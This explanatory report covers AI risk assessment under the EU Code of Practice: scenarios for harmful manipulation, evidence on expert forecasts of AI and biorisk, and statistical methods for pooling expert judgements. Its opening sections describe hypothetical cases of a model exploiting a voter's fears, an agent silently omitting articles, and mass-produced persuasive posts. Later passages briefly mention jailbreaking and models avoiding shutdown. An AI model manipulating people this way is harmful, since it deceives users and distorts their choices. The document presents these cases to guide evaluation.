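In March 2026, the Code's signatories discussed scenarios for harmful manipulation at their taskforce's third meeting. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models, introduced the scenarios, which drew on stakeholder input. Transluce grouped the scenarios by how a person encounters the model or its output: in a chatbot, in a third party's application, through an agent acting on the person's behalf, or in content that spreads after a model writes it. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy, such scenarios are meant to guide how companies test AI systems.

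The Code's description of harmful manipulation emphasizes multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes harmful manipulation from beneficial persuasion, in which a model uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest. It describes harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices, for example by frightening someone into a bad decision about their health.

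To see why the point of contact matters, suppose a country is about to vote on a pension reform, and a well-funded group wants to defeat it by deceiving voters.

In the chatbot scenario, a voter asks about her pension over several evenings. The model infers that she fears poverty and exploits that fear. To test for this, evaluators would have people hold long conversations with the model, then compare their beliefs and choices with a control group's. The provider controls this setting almost completely, since it runs the chatbot and can add safeguards.

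If the voter instead uses a budgeting app built on the same model, the app's owner writes the instructions the model receives. The owner might tell it to mention, whenever pensions come up, that the reform will ruin people her age. Evaluators would have to test whether the model follows instructions like these. They would also have to switch off any safeguards that exist only in the provider's own chatbot.

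An agent can manipulate a user without making any arguments. For example, if a voter asks it to collect ten articles on a reform, it could leave out every article in favour. A test that scored only the agent's arguments would not detect this. Evaluators would need to compare the ten articles with all those the agent could have chosen.

When a group uses a model to write and spread thousands of posts, the people who read them may never have used the model and may not know that it wrote them. Evaluators can show sample posts to readers and measure the effect. To estimate the harm, they must also know how many people will see the posts, which depends on the group's budget, how many accounts it has and how well social media platforms filter its posts. Evaluators have to get those figures from specialists or records.

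In a hypothetical case, manipulative conversations reach 20,000 voters and change the votes of 5 in 100, while posts reach 5 million voters and change the votes of 1 in 1,000. The conversations would change 1,000 votes and the posts 5,000. A provider that tested only conversations would find the most persuasive use of its model but miss the posts, which would change five times as many votes.

Published tests cover some of these settings better than others. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google study with 10,101 participants, included interactions between people and a model on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. This design suits the chatbot setting best and provides less evidence about an agent's omissions or posts that strangers read. Anthropic's simulated influence campaign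 with Mythos 5.1 is closer to the setting of such posts, but it had no human targets.

A provider could hardly test everything at this scale. Four settings, three subjects and three countries make 36 combinations, and dividing 10,101 participants evenly would leave about 280 for each, before any split into treatment and control groups. Someone has to decide which combinations matter most, and stakeholders can help a good deal with that. A debt adviser knows which apps her clients trust, and an election official knows which rumours reached polling stations last time. Consultation lets them influence what researchers measure, which participants in a manipulation study don't do because their part is to provide the reactions being measured.

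It is unclear how far the scenarios have affected providers' work. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July the AI Office explained how data on the use of released models can complement pre-release tests. Such data could reveal manipulative conversations or apps, but would reveal much less about posts copied elsewhere. CADE's summary does not mention the manipulation scenarios, and no signatory appears to have published a scenario that it traces to the March discussion.

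### Objections to consultation

People who volunteer for a consultation have spare time and strong opinions, and they rarely resemble the population, so a panel of 119 volunteers cannot settle how much Europeans value privacy. This is less of a problem when the aim is to discover harms, and a representative sample can even be the wrong choice. If one person in 1,000 has experienced a particular harm, a random sample of 119 people has only about an 11 percent chance of including anyone who has. If one in four members of a victims' support group has experienced it, a panel of ten members has about a 94 percent chance. For questions of value, organisers can draw a citizens' panel by lot, though those who accept the invitation may still differ from those who decline.

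Companies can also consult for show, or listen mainly to well-organised groups. The drafting of the Code provides some evidence on both points. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the consultation, followed by 354 and 336 survey responses. ALLAI puts the total number of contributors at more than a thousand, but complains that the final text reflects few views from outside industry. It says that the drafters held a small number of open rounds and then, in the last stages, several closed workshops for providers. In its view, the Code largely formalises what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing.

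The European Commission confirms that it offered dedicated workshops to providers and to representatives of member states, and adds that the chairs planned further workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build on the models. Providers know which tests are feasible, which is a legitimate reason to include them but a weaker reason to exclude others.

ALLAI's commentary also contains the best evidence that consultation can work. Earlier drafts separated "selected" from "other" systemic risks and treated risks to fundamental rights as secondary. ALLAI objected, and the final version dropped the distinction. ALLAI was one of many organisations taking part, so it is impossible to tell how much its comments contributed. The change was substantial because it affects which risks a provider has to consider when writing scenarios.

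Outsiders could see that change because the drafters published successive drafts. Providers usually don't publish drafts of their internal scenarios, so outsiders can't check whether a workshop changed them. The obvious remedy is to publish a summary of what participants raised, what the provider changed and why it rejected the rest. A written response like the one OpenAI gave the Collective Intelligence Project is a start, but a company can respond without changing anything.

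Civil society groups have interests too. An association of dentists might exaggerate the damage from ransomware to win subsidies for better backups. The provider can check a factual claim like this against hospital records or interviews with individual practices, but it cannot check a value judgement that way. This is a reason to put questions of value to a randomly selected panel and to treat associations mainly as sources of information.

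Some scenarios contain details that would help an attacker, such as the steps by which a novice might make a pathogen, and a provider cannot share these at a public meeting. But it can often divide the scenario. Specialists with the necessary clearance examine how the attack would happen, and the wider group considers what follows if it succeeds, such as a full hospital and schools closed for an unknown period. The Code allows for this when it combines cooperation with stakeholders with "proportionate protection of sensitive information". However, people who cannot see the first half of a scenario have to take its plausibility on trust.

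The objection that seems hardest to answer is that most people have never experienced the harms in question. Nobody has lived through an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, and someone asked to imagine one may describe what they have seen in films. A partial answer is that people have often experienced similar consequences from other causes. A care-home manager who worked through 2020 knows what happens when half the staff are ill, whatever the origin of the virus. Her experience can help in judging how severe an outbreak would be, but not how likely it is.

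The rest of the reply depends on how a provider uses the answers. The *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* says that scenario writing aims to imagine possible outcomes that can guide present action, not to predict accurately. If 40 of 119 people write about disinformation, a provider should not conclude that disinformation is likely, since many of them may have read about it that week. *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a systematic review of scenario methods by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, likewise says that these methods make it possible to identify risks and benefits early.

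A provider could cheaply test whether lay people identify risks that specialists would have missed. Before a workshop, its specialists would write and seal their own list of harms. Afterwards, other specialists would judge which of the workshop's additions were plausible, without knowing where each item came from. If several workshops added nothing that these judges accepted, the argument that consultation reveals overlooked harms would be weaker for that kind of risk, and the provider would have to justify further consultation on grounds of fairness or values.

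## How accurate expert judgements of AI risk have been

When setting their safety margins, signatories of the Code have to consider how accurate earlier risk assessments were. Forecasters have predicted AI models' test scores and when models would reach particular skills, and these predictions can be compared with what happened. Estimates of the yearly probability of a catastrophe can't be checked this way, because a year without one is by far the most likely result whether the true probability is 0.3 percent or 1.5 percent.

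### Scoring a forecast

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked participants in a tournament when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments) had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 percent, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. Forecasts can be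 scored by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0. The superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the specialists about 0.84. Both groups would have done far better by saying 50 percent, which scores 0.25. But if AI had fallen short, their forecasts would have scored about 0.0005 and 0.007. One question reveals little about a forecaster's skill, so analysts average the scores over many questions.

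The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 30 percent chance expects to score 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.25 by saying 10 or 50 percent. The institute now converts the score to a scale called the Brier Index when it compares language models with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that 50 percent on this scale matches coin-flip guessing and 100 percent means perfect foresight.

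Averaging doesn't help much with rare events, because even a long period without one is only weak evidence for a much lower estimate over a low one. If one panel put the yearly chance of a large epidemic at 0.3 percent and another put it at 1.5 percent, ten years without one would favour the first panel's estimate by odds of only 1.13 to 1.

*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new kinds of forecasting tournament, argues that long-term debates stall because there are no reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims. One substitute is to pay participants for predicting each other's answers, on the theory that someone who weighs evidence well can also anticipate what other careful people will conclude. The institute tried this in 2022. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, from every source, than the rest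 did. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right, since people who share a mistake can also predict each other's answers well.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters from June to October 2022. They estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources, read each other's reasoning, and could then revise their estimates. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments.

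The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent and the chance of human extinction from any cause at 6 percent. The median superforecaster put the chance of catastrophe at 9 percent and of extinction at 1 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

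In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views during months of argument. They suggest that participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views as embarrassing feedback became a more distant prospect. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The same people overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

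The format may also have been at fault. Participants who commented on the announcement complained about slow written exchanges, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. The institute later tried a more intensive version with 22 people, half of them sceptics who put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1 percent and half people who put it at 25 percent. The institute's research director says in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. By the end they largely understood each other's arguments but still disagreed.

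Part of their disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the worried group gave 40 percent. These long-run estimates are fairly close, but they are of little use to a provider that has to assess a model it will release this year.

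### What happened to the 2022 forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They included four results on AI benchmarks, and the specialists had given each one a higher probability than the superforecasters had.

| Result that AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
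| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the four results are not independent, because someone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong on all of them. The participants also stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

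Across all the resolved questions, specialists working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute still found no evidence that the median beat the extended trend. A provider that pays for a panel to forecast next year's phishing losses should therefore at least plot the losses from the past five years first.

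In the tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risks, and the most accurate quarter held no consistent position on those risks. The data therefore don't support giving more weight to the specialists' higher estimates of AI risk because of their better record on the four AI benchmarks.

### Biological risk: the 2025 study

A study of biological weapons comes closer to the scenarios that providers write. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 percent.

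The researchers then asked how this figure would change if models reached particular capabilities by early 2026. One such capability was matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot complicated laboratory procedures. In that case, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.5 percent, five times the earlier figure.

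The specialists also forecast the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median specialist expected a yearly risk of 1.25 percent. With two measures in place, the median forecast fell to 0.4 percent. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA would be legally required to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. A provider could use such an estimate to compare safeguards, but it is still a belief about how well they would work.

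Most of the panel expected models to match the top team on the virology test only after 2030, but in April 2025, within months of the survey, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 already did. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8 percent on the test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

Taken literally, the panel's answers imply that its estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5 percent, because models have met the condition. But a panellist who was surprised by how early o3 passed the test might conclude that it was a poorer sign of danger than it had seemed, and that someone who passes it still lacks much of what an attack requires. Another might keep the 1.5 percent and conclude that the danger has arrived sooner. The organisers cannot tell from the original answers which conclusion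 a panellist would draw, so they would have to ask again.

### A test of one step in the path to harm

A laboratory trial gives some support to the first reaction. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from mid-2025. The three most important tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing AAV, the harmless virus mentioned in the discussion of Anthropic's tests.

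*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results of a wet lab trial with forecasts made before they came out. The 77 forecasters were superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and they predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. The median forecast was 12 percent without language models and 27 percent with them. The actual figures were 6.6 percent without them (about five people) and 5.2 percent with them (about four people). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models, but the forecast of 27 percent would have meant about twenty successes in the group that used them.

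This time the panel made the opposite error and overestimated how much the models would help. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the techniques are for beginners. The superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8 and 16 percent, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

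When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The trial tested one step in the scenario and led some forecasters to revise their estimate of the overall risk, but it couldn't show whether either median was accurate. It also involved models that are now more than a year old.

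### The expert panel in 2026

One-off studies can't show whether forecasters learn from such mistakes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel, LEAP, that the institute now surveys every month. It includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports a survey on the effects of AI on AI research. It concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

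*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a later survey that repeated a summer 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040. The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

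Nobody will be able to score that forecast for a long time, and the outcome will depend on a vote by panellists. The panel's short-range questions are more useful for checking accuracy. One is about METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes 50% of the time. Repeating such questions will show whether panellists adjust too little or too much after their earlier forecasts fail.

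### Do the errors run in one direction?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast models would improve on tests, but they have overestimated progress in some other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, they were too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. In the laboratory trial, forecasters also overestimated how much access to a capable model would help beginners.

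There is no comparable test for estimates of catastrophic harm. Experts' errors on capability don't show whether their estimates of harm are too high or too low, because harm also depends on what people do with a capability and how others respond. Suppose ransomware costs small firms €100 million a year, and a panel predicts that losses will triple when models become able to run whole attacks unaided, which it expects in 2030. Models instead manage this in 2027, but losses rise by only a fifth because firms improve their backups. The panel's forecast of €100 million for 2028 is too low, since losses reach €120 million, but its forecast of €300 million for 2031 is far too high.

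If a risk estimate assumed that a capability would arrive late and it arrives earlier, the risk in the next few years is higher than estimated, other things being equal. Anyone who thinks that other factors cancel out the increase should say which ones. The sensible response is to put the new date into the risk model and reconsider each later step. Multiplying every estimate of harm by some factor because experts were wrong about how AI would perform on mathematics tests would be much harder to defend.

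### Biases, and the steps meant to reduce them

**Overconfidence** means stating probabilities too close to 0 or 100 percent, or ranges too narrow to contain the truth as often as claimed. The superforecasters' average of 9.7 percent for the four AI results looks like an example, although four related questions aren't enough to prove it. Training helps somewhat. *Developing expert political judgment* found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores on geopolitical questions by 6 to 11 percent, but the training targeted several faults, not only overconfidence. Organisers can also ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess. Some organisers test experts' calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often things prove true, by asking seed questions whose answers the organisers already know. Some also use the results to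 weight the experts.

However, *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises research in which people tended to overestimate small probabilities and to avoid figures near 0 or 1. For example, a panellist who thinks an attack extremely unlikely may write 1 percent because 0.01 percent feels reckless. Karger, the institute's research director, concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

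**Anchoring** is the influence of the first number or scale a person sees on their estimate. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it used percentages. The version with odds also gave examples of very unlikely events, so the use of odds may not explain the whole difference. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought that specialists and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but the survey did not test them.

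To keep experts from influencing one another's first estimates, organisers usually collect them privately before sharing any. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary and then revise. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between the first and second estimates. Neither method helps if the briefing paper contains an anchor, such as a famous scientist's estimate of 10 percent. Organisers can leave such figures out, or give half the panel the question in odds and half in percentages and see how far the answers diverge.

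**Availability** is the tendency to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. A panel that met the week after the attack on Hugging Face would probably have rated rogue agents as more dangerous than it would have a month earlier, by more than the new evidence justified. No study of AI risk forecasts appears to have measured this effect. Elicitors try to reduce it by starting with past frequencies and asking panellists to look for evidence on every scenario, including the less memorable ones.

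Self-selection affects who joins a panel and who stays. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which devotes much of its attention to extinction risks, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Specialists were also much more likely to drop out, with 51 percent leaving compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. The panel was therefore not a cross-section of the field. The remaining specialists were not necessarily wrong, since people may join such a movement because they have studied the risks.

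Differences in who agrees to take part can greatly distort a panel's median. Suppose 30 of a field's 100 specialists put a risk at 10 percent and the other 70 put it at 0.1 percent. If 60 percent of the worried specialists accept an invitation but only 20 percent of the others do, the panel will have 18 worried members and 14 unworried ones. Its median will be 10 percent, a hundred times the median for the field. Careful questioning cannot correct this later, so the organisers have to choose invitees by a stated rule, pay enough that unworried people take part, and publish how many people refused or left.

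### Indicators with a date attached

The best way to learn whether to trust a panel's harm estimates would be to have the panel forecast observable indicators for each scenario, then score the forecasts on a fixed date. For ransomware, a panel could predict the number of insurance claims from firms with fewer than 50 employees during 2027, the share of simulated phishing emails that staff open, and the share of investigated attacks in which criminals used a language model, each of which corresponds to part of the risk model. The panellists would also write down in advance how each result would change their estimate of the total damage. On the chosen date, the provider would compare the panellists' accuracy with each other's and with that of a forecast that extends the past trend.

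The date of the check has to be fixed beforehand because a provider that can choose it may wait for a convenient moment. The written commitments matter too, since people can explain away almost any result after seeing it. If claims double and a panellist who had promised to raise the damage estimate doesn't raise it, the others can ask why.

Indicators won't settle every dispute. In the institute's debate between sceptics and worried participants, the best short-term indicator the organisers could find would have closed, on average, only about one of the 25 percentage points between them by 2030. This is partly because the sceptics thought that evidence strong enough to change their estimate was unlikely to appear. They said their estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent if an independent body found that models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But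 they gave this only about a 1 percent chance of happening, so the expected change in their estimate was less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Ransomware is a more promising case because it causes losses every year, so researchers can check the estimate of damage itself against successive results. For an engineered pathogen, indicators can test only the earlier steps, such as whether novices succeed in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts for one such test, a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Their median forecaster expects 7 percent of novices with access to the models to complete the three tasks. If 25 percent did so, compared with only 5 percent of novices using the internet alone, the panel's median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

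## How to combine experts who disagree

Suppose a provider asks three specialists how likely its new model is to contribute to a large ransomware campaign within a year, and they answer 1, 5 and 40 percent. The provider has committed not to release the model if the probability exceeds 10 percent. To apply that limit, it has to combine the three answers into one, which statisticians call pooling. Whether the result exceeds 10 percent depends on the pooling rule it chooses.

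| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result | Over the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the three answers and divide by three | 15.3% | Yes |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 5% | No |
| Geometric mean of the odds | Multiply the three odds, take the cube root and convert back to a probability | 6.6% | No |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 40 percent corresponds to odds of about 0.67. The EU Code prescribes no rule for pooling experts' answers, so a provider that sees the answers before choosing a rule can choose one that leads to the decision it wants.

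### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean, also called linear pooling, makes sense if any of the three specialists might be right and nobody can tell which. Choosing one of them at random and adopting that person's answer would give, on average, a 15.3 percent chance of a campaign. High answers dominate the result, and here the most worried specialist accounts for 13.3 of the 15.3 points.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this rule. Its simulation repeatedly picks an expert at random, with equal probability, and uses that expert's answers for every factor in the risk model. Keeping each expert's answers together matters because averaging each factor separately can distort the result. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10 percent success rate, and another expects 1,000 attacks with a 1 percent success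 rate. Both expect ten successful attacks. A provider that averaged each factor first would get 550 attacks at 5.5 percent, or about 30 successes, which is about three times what either expert expects.

Taking the median treats extreme answers as probable mistakes. If the worried specialist said 90 percent instead of 40, the median would still be 5 percent. This protects the result from a panellist who misreads the question or exaggerates to sway the decision, but it also discards a warning from the only panellist who knows about a new kind of attack.

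Taking the geometric mean of the odds is often called log-odds pooling because it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. It is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If the least worried specialist said 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the pooled figure would fall from 6.6 to 1.5 percent, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 15.3 to 15.0 percent. One very confident optimist can therefore largely override everyone else, which is a serious drawback when estimating the risk of catastrophe.

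The main attraction of log-odds pooling is consistency when new evidence arrives. Suppose an incident persuades all three specialists to triple their odds. The combined odds then triple too, whether the specialists update before or after the provider pools their answers. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. The result is 27.7 percent if the specialists update first, but 35.2 percent if the provider pools their original answers and then triples the odds.

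When experts give ranges, many analysts average the ends, which is easy but often misleading. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90 percent range runs from 0 to 1 and another whose range runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps the disagreement visible, with some probability near 0 and some near 11.

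The shortcut of averaging experts' ranges also performs badly on real questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that a standard statistical test would reject the averaged ranges as inaccurate in 18 of 33 commissioned studies. Combining whole distributions seems to improve even a single best guess, an advantage that a provider loses if it collects only best guesses from its experts. Over 570 predictions, Cooke and his co-authors found that the average of the experts' medians typically missed the truth by 1.46 times as much as the median of their distributions combined with equal weights.

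### Cooke's classical model

All these rules give each panellist equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which instead gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, meaning questions to which the analyst knows the answer or will soon learn it. For example, in a study of food poisoning for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

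For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a 5th percentile (a value the truth has only a 5 percent chance of falling below), a 50th and a 95th. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth will fall in the intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After N questions, the analyst works out the share s of true answers that actually fell in each interval, and calculates

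2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

adding up over the four intervals and counting an empty interval as zero. The result is 0 when the shares match p exactly and grows as they diverge. For a perfectly calibrated expert and a large number of independent questions, it follows a known distribution, the chi-square with three degrees of freedom. The expert's calibration score is the p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

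Here is how three experts might score on ten seed questions.

| Expert | Shares in the four intervals | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For B, the sum is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45), doubled because the shares are symmetrical, which gives 0.311. Multiplying by 20 gives 6.22. B's 90 percent ranges missed the truth four times in ten, A's once and C's six times. Small differences in the number of misses therefore produce very large differences in score.

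Calibration alone would reward experts for vague answers, so the model also measures how informative each expert is. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) defines this as how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat or similarly neutral one, which covers all the experts' answers to the question plus a margin. Suppose the neutral distribution is flat from 0 to 100 gangs. An expert with a median of 50 and a 90 percent range of 30 to 70 scores 0.55. Halving that range to 40 to 60 roughly doubles the score, to 1.15. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the questions.

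An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst then takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions. Without the cut-off, an expert could sometimes gain in the long run by stating probabilities they don't believe. The theory doesn't fix the level of the cut-off, so the software tries different levels and keeps the one at which the combined distribution scores best on the seed questions.

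If the three experts in the table are equally informative, A gets nearly seven times B's weight and several hundred times C's. Suppose they are the panel from the ransomware example. If A said 5 percent, B 1 percent and C 40 percent, the weighted mean is 4.6 percent, and the provider can release its model. If A said 40 percent, B 5 percent and C 1 percent, the weighted mean is 35 percent. In both cases the result depends mostly on A's estimate, because of how the experts answered ten questions about other matters.

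One expert can also receive all the weight, and the weights can shift when the seed questions change. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and his co-authors recalculated the weights with every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke stresses that an expert with zero weight isn't "rejected", since a smaller group may already capture that expert's views. A provider might still find it awkward to explain in a Model Report that it consulted 20 experts but used only one expert's judgments.

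### Do performance weights predict better?

The classical model has an advantage on the seed questions, because they determine its weights. Cooke and Goossens, who published the results of 45 commissioned studies in 2008, found that performance weights beat equal weights on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the model would do on others. Researchers seldom learn the answers to a study's main questions, so they usually hold back some seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and test the result on the ones they held back.

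Clemen reanalysed 14 studies, removing one question at a time. Performance weights did better in nine, but if the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would still occur about 21 percent of the time. In a later analysis of 40 studies, Lin and Cheng likewise found no significant difference, although their earlier analysis of 28 had favoured performance weights. Colson and Cooke point out large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and the published ones.

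They also argue, convincingly, that removing one question at a time is an unfair test of performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another says 20 percent. Ten tosses give five heads and five tails, so the two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50 percent chance. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted chance of tails drops to 32 percent, just before the method has to predict the missing tail. Removing a head has the reverse effect, so each test shifts weight toward the expert who is worse at predicting the removed toss.

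In his *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke instead split the seed questions in each of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of such a result by chance at 0.12 percent, but that is the probability of 21 or more successes, and the probability of 20 or more is about 0.5 percent. Both figures assume that the comparisons are independent, but the two halves of a study share the same experts.

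The larger tests give stronger evidence. Colson and Cooke used 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, calculated weights from every possible selection of about 80 percent of each study's seed questions, and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies. Cooke and his co-authors later found that they did better in 42 of 49, which would happen by chance less than once in a million times if the two methods were equally good.

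In these tests, "better" means a higher product of calibration and informativeness. On calibration alone, equal weights did better on the held-back questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Neither score is bad, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights did better overall because they gave narrower ranges, which help a hospital decide how many beds to keep free. A provider setting a safety margin may care more about the chance that losses exceed the top of the range, and for that purpose the 42 out of 49 result is weaker evidence for performance weights.

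Performance weights also sometimes fail. In a study of surgical procedures, equal weights did better no matter how many seed questions Colson and Cooke used to calculate performance weights. The best predictor of their success was how well calibrated the panel's best expert was. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions made a clear difference. Performance weighting gives more weight to well-calibrated experts, so it can help little when a panel has none.

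In most panels, the experts who score well are probably not just lucky or less tired on the day. Cooke and his co-authors tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, a thousand times per study. If differences between experts were only noise, shuffling would leave the spread of scores about the same. One measure they compared was the panel's average calibration. By chance, the real average should exceed 95 percent of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that differences between experts might be only noise in about a fifth of the panels.

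In the same data, about three-quarters of the 530 experts would fail the calibration test at the usual 5 percent level. Equal weighting partly hides this problem, because overconfident experts who disagree produce a wide combined range, but it doesn't help when they are all wrong in the same direction.

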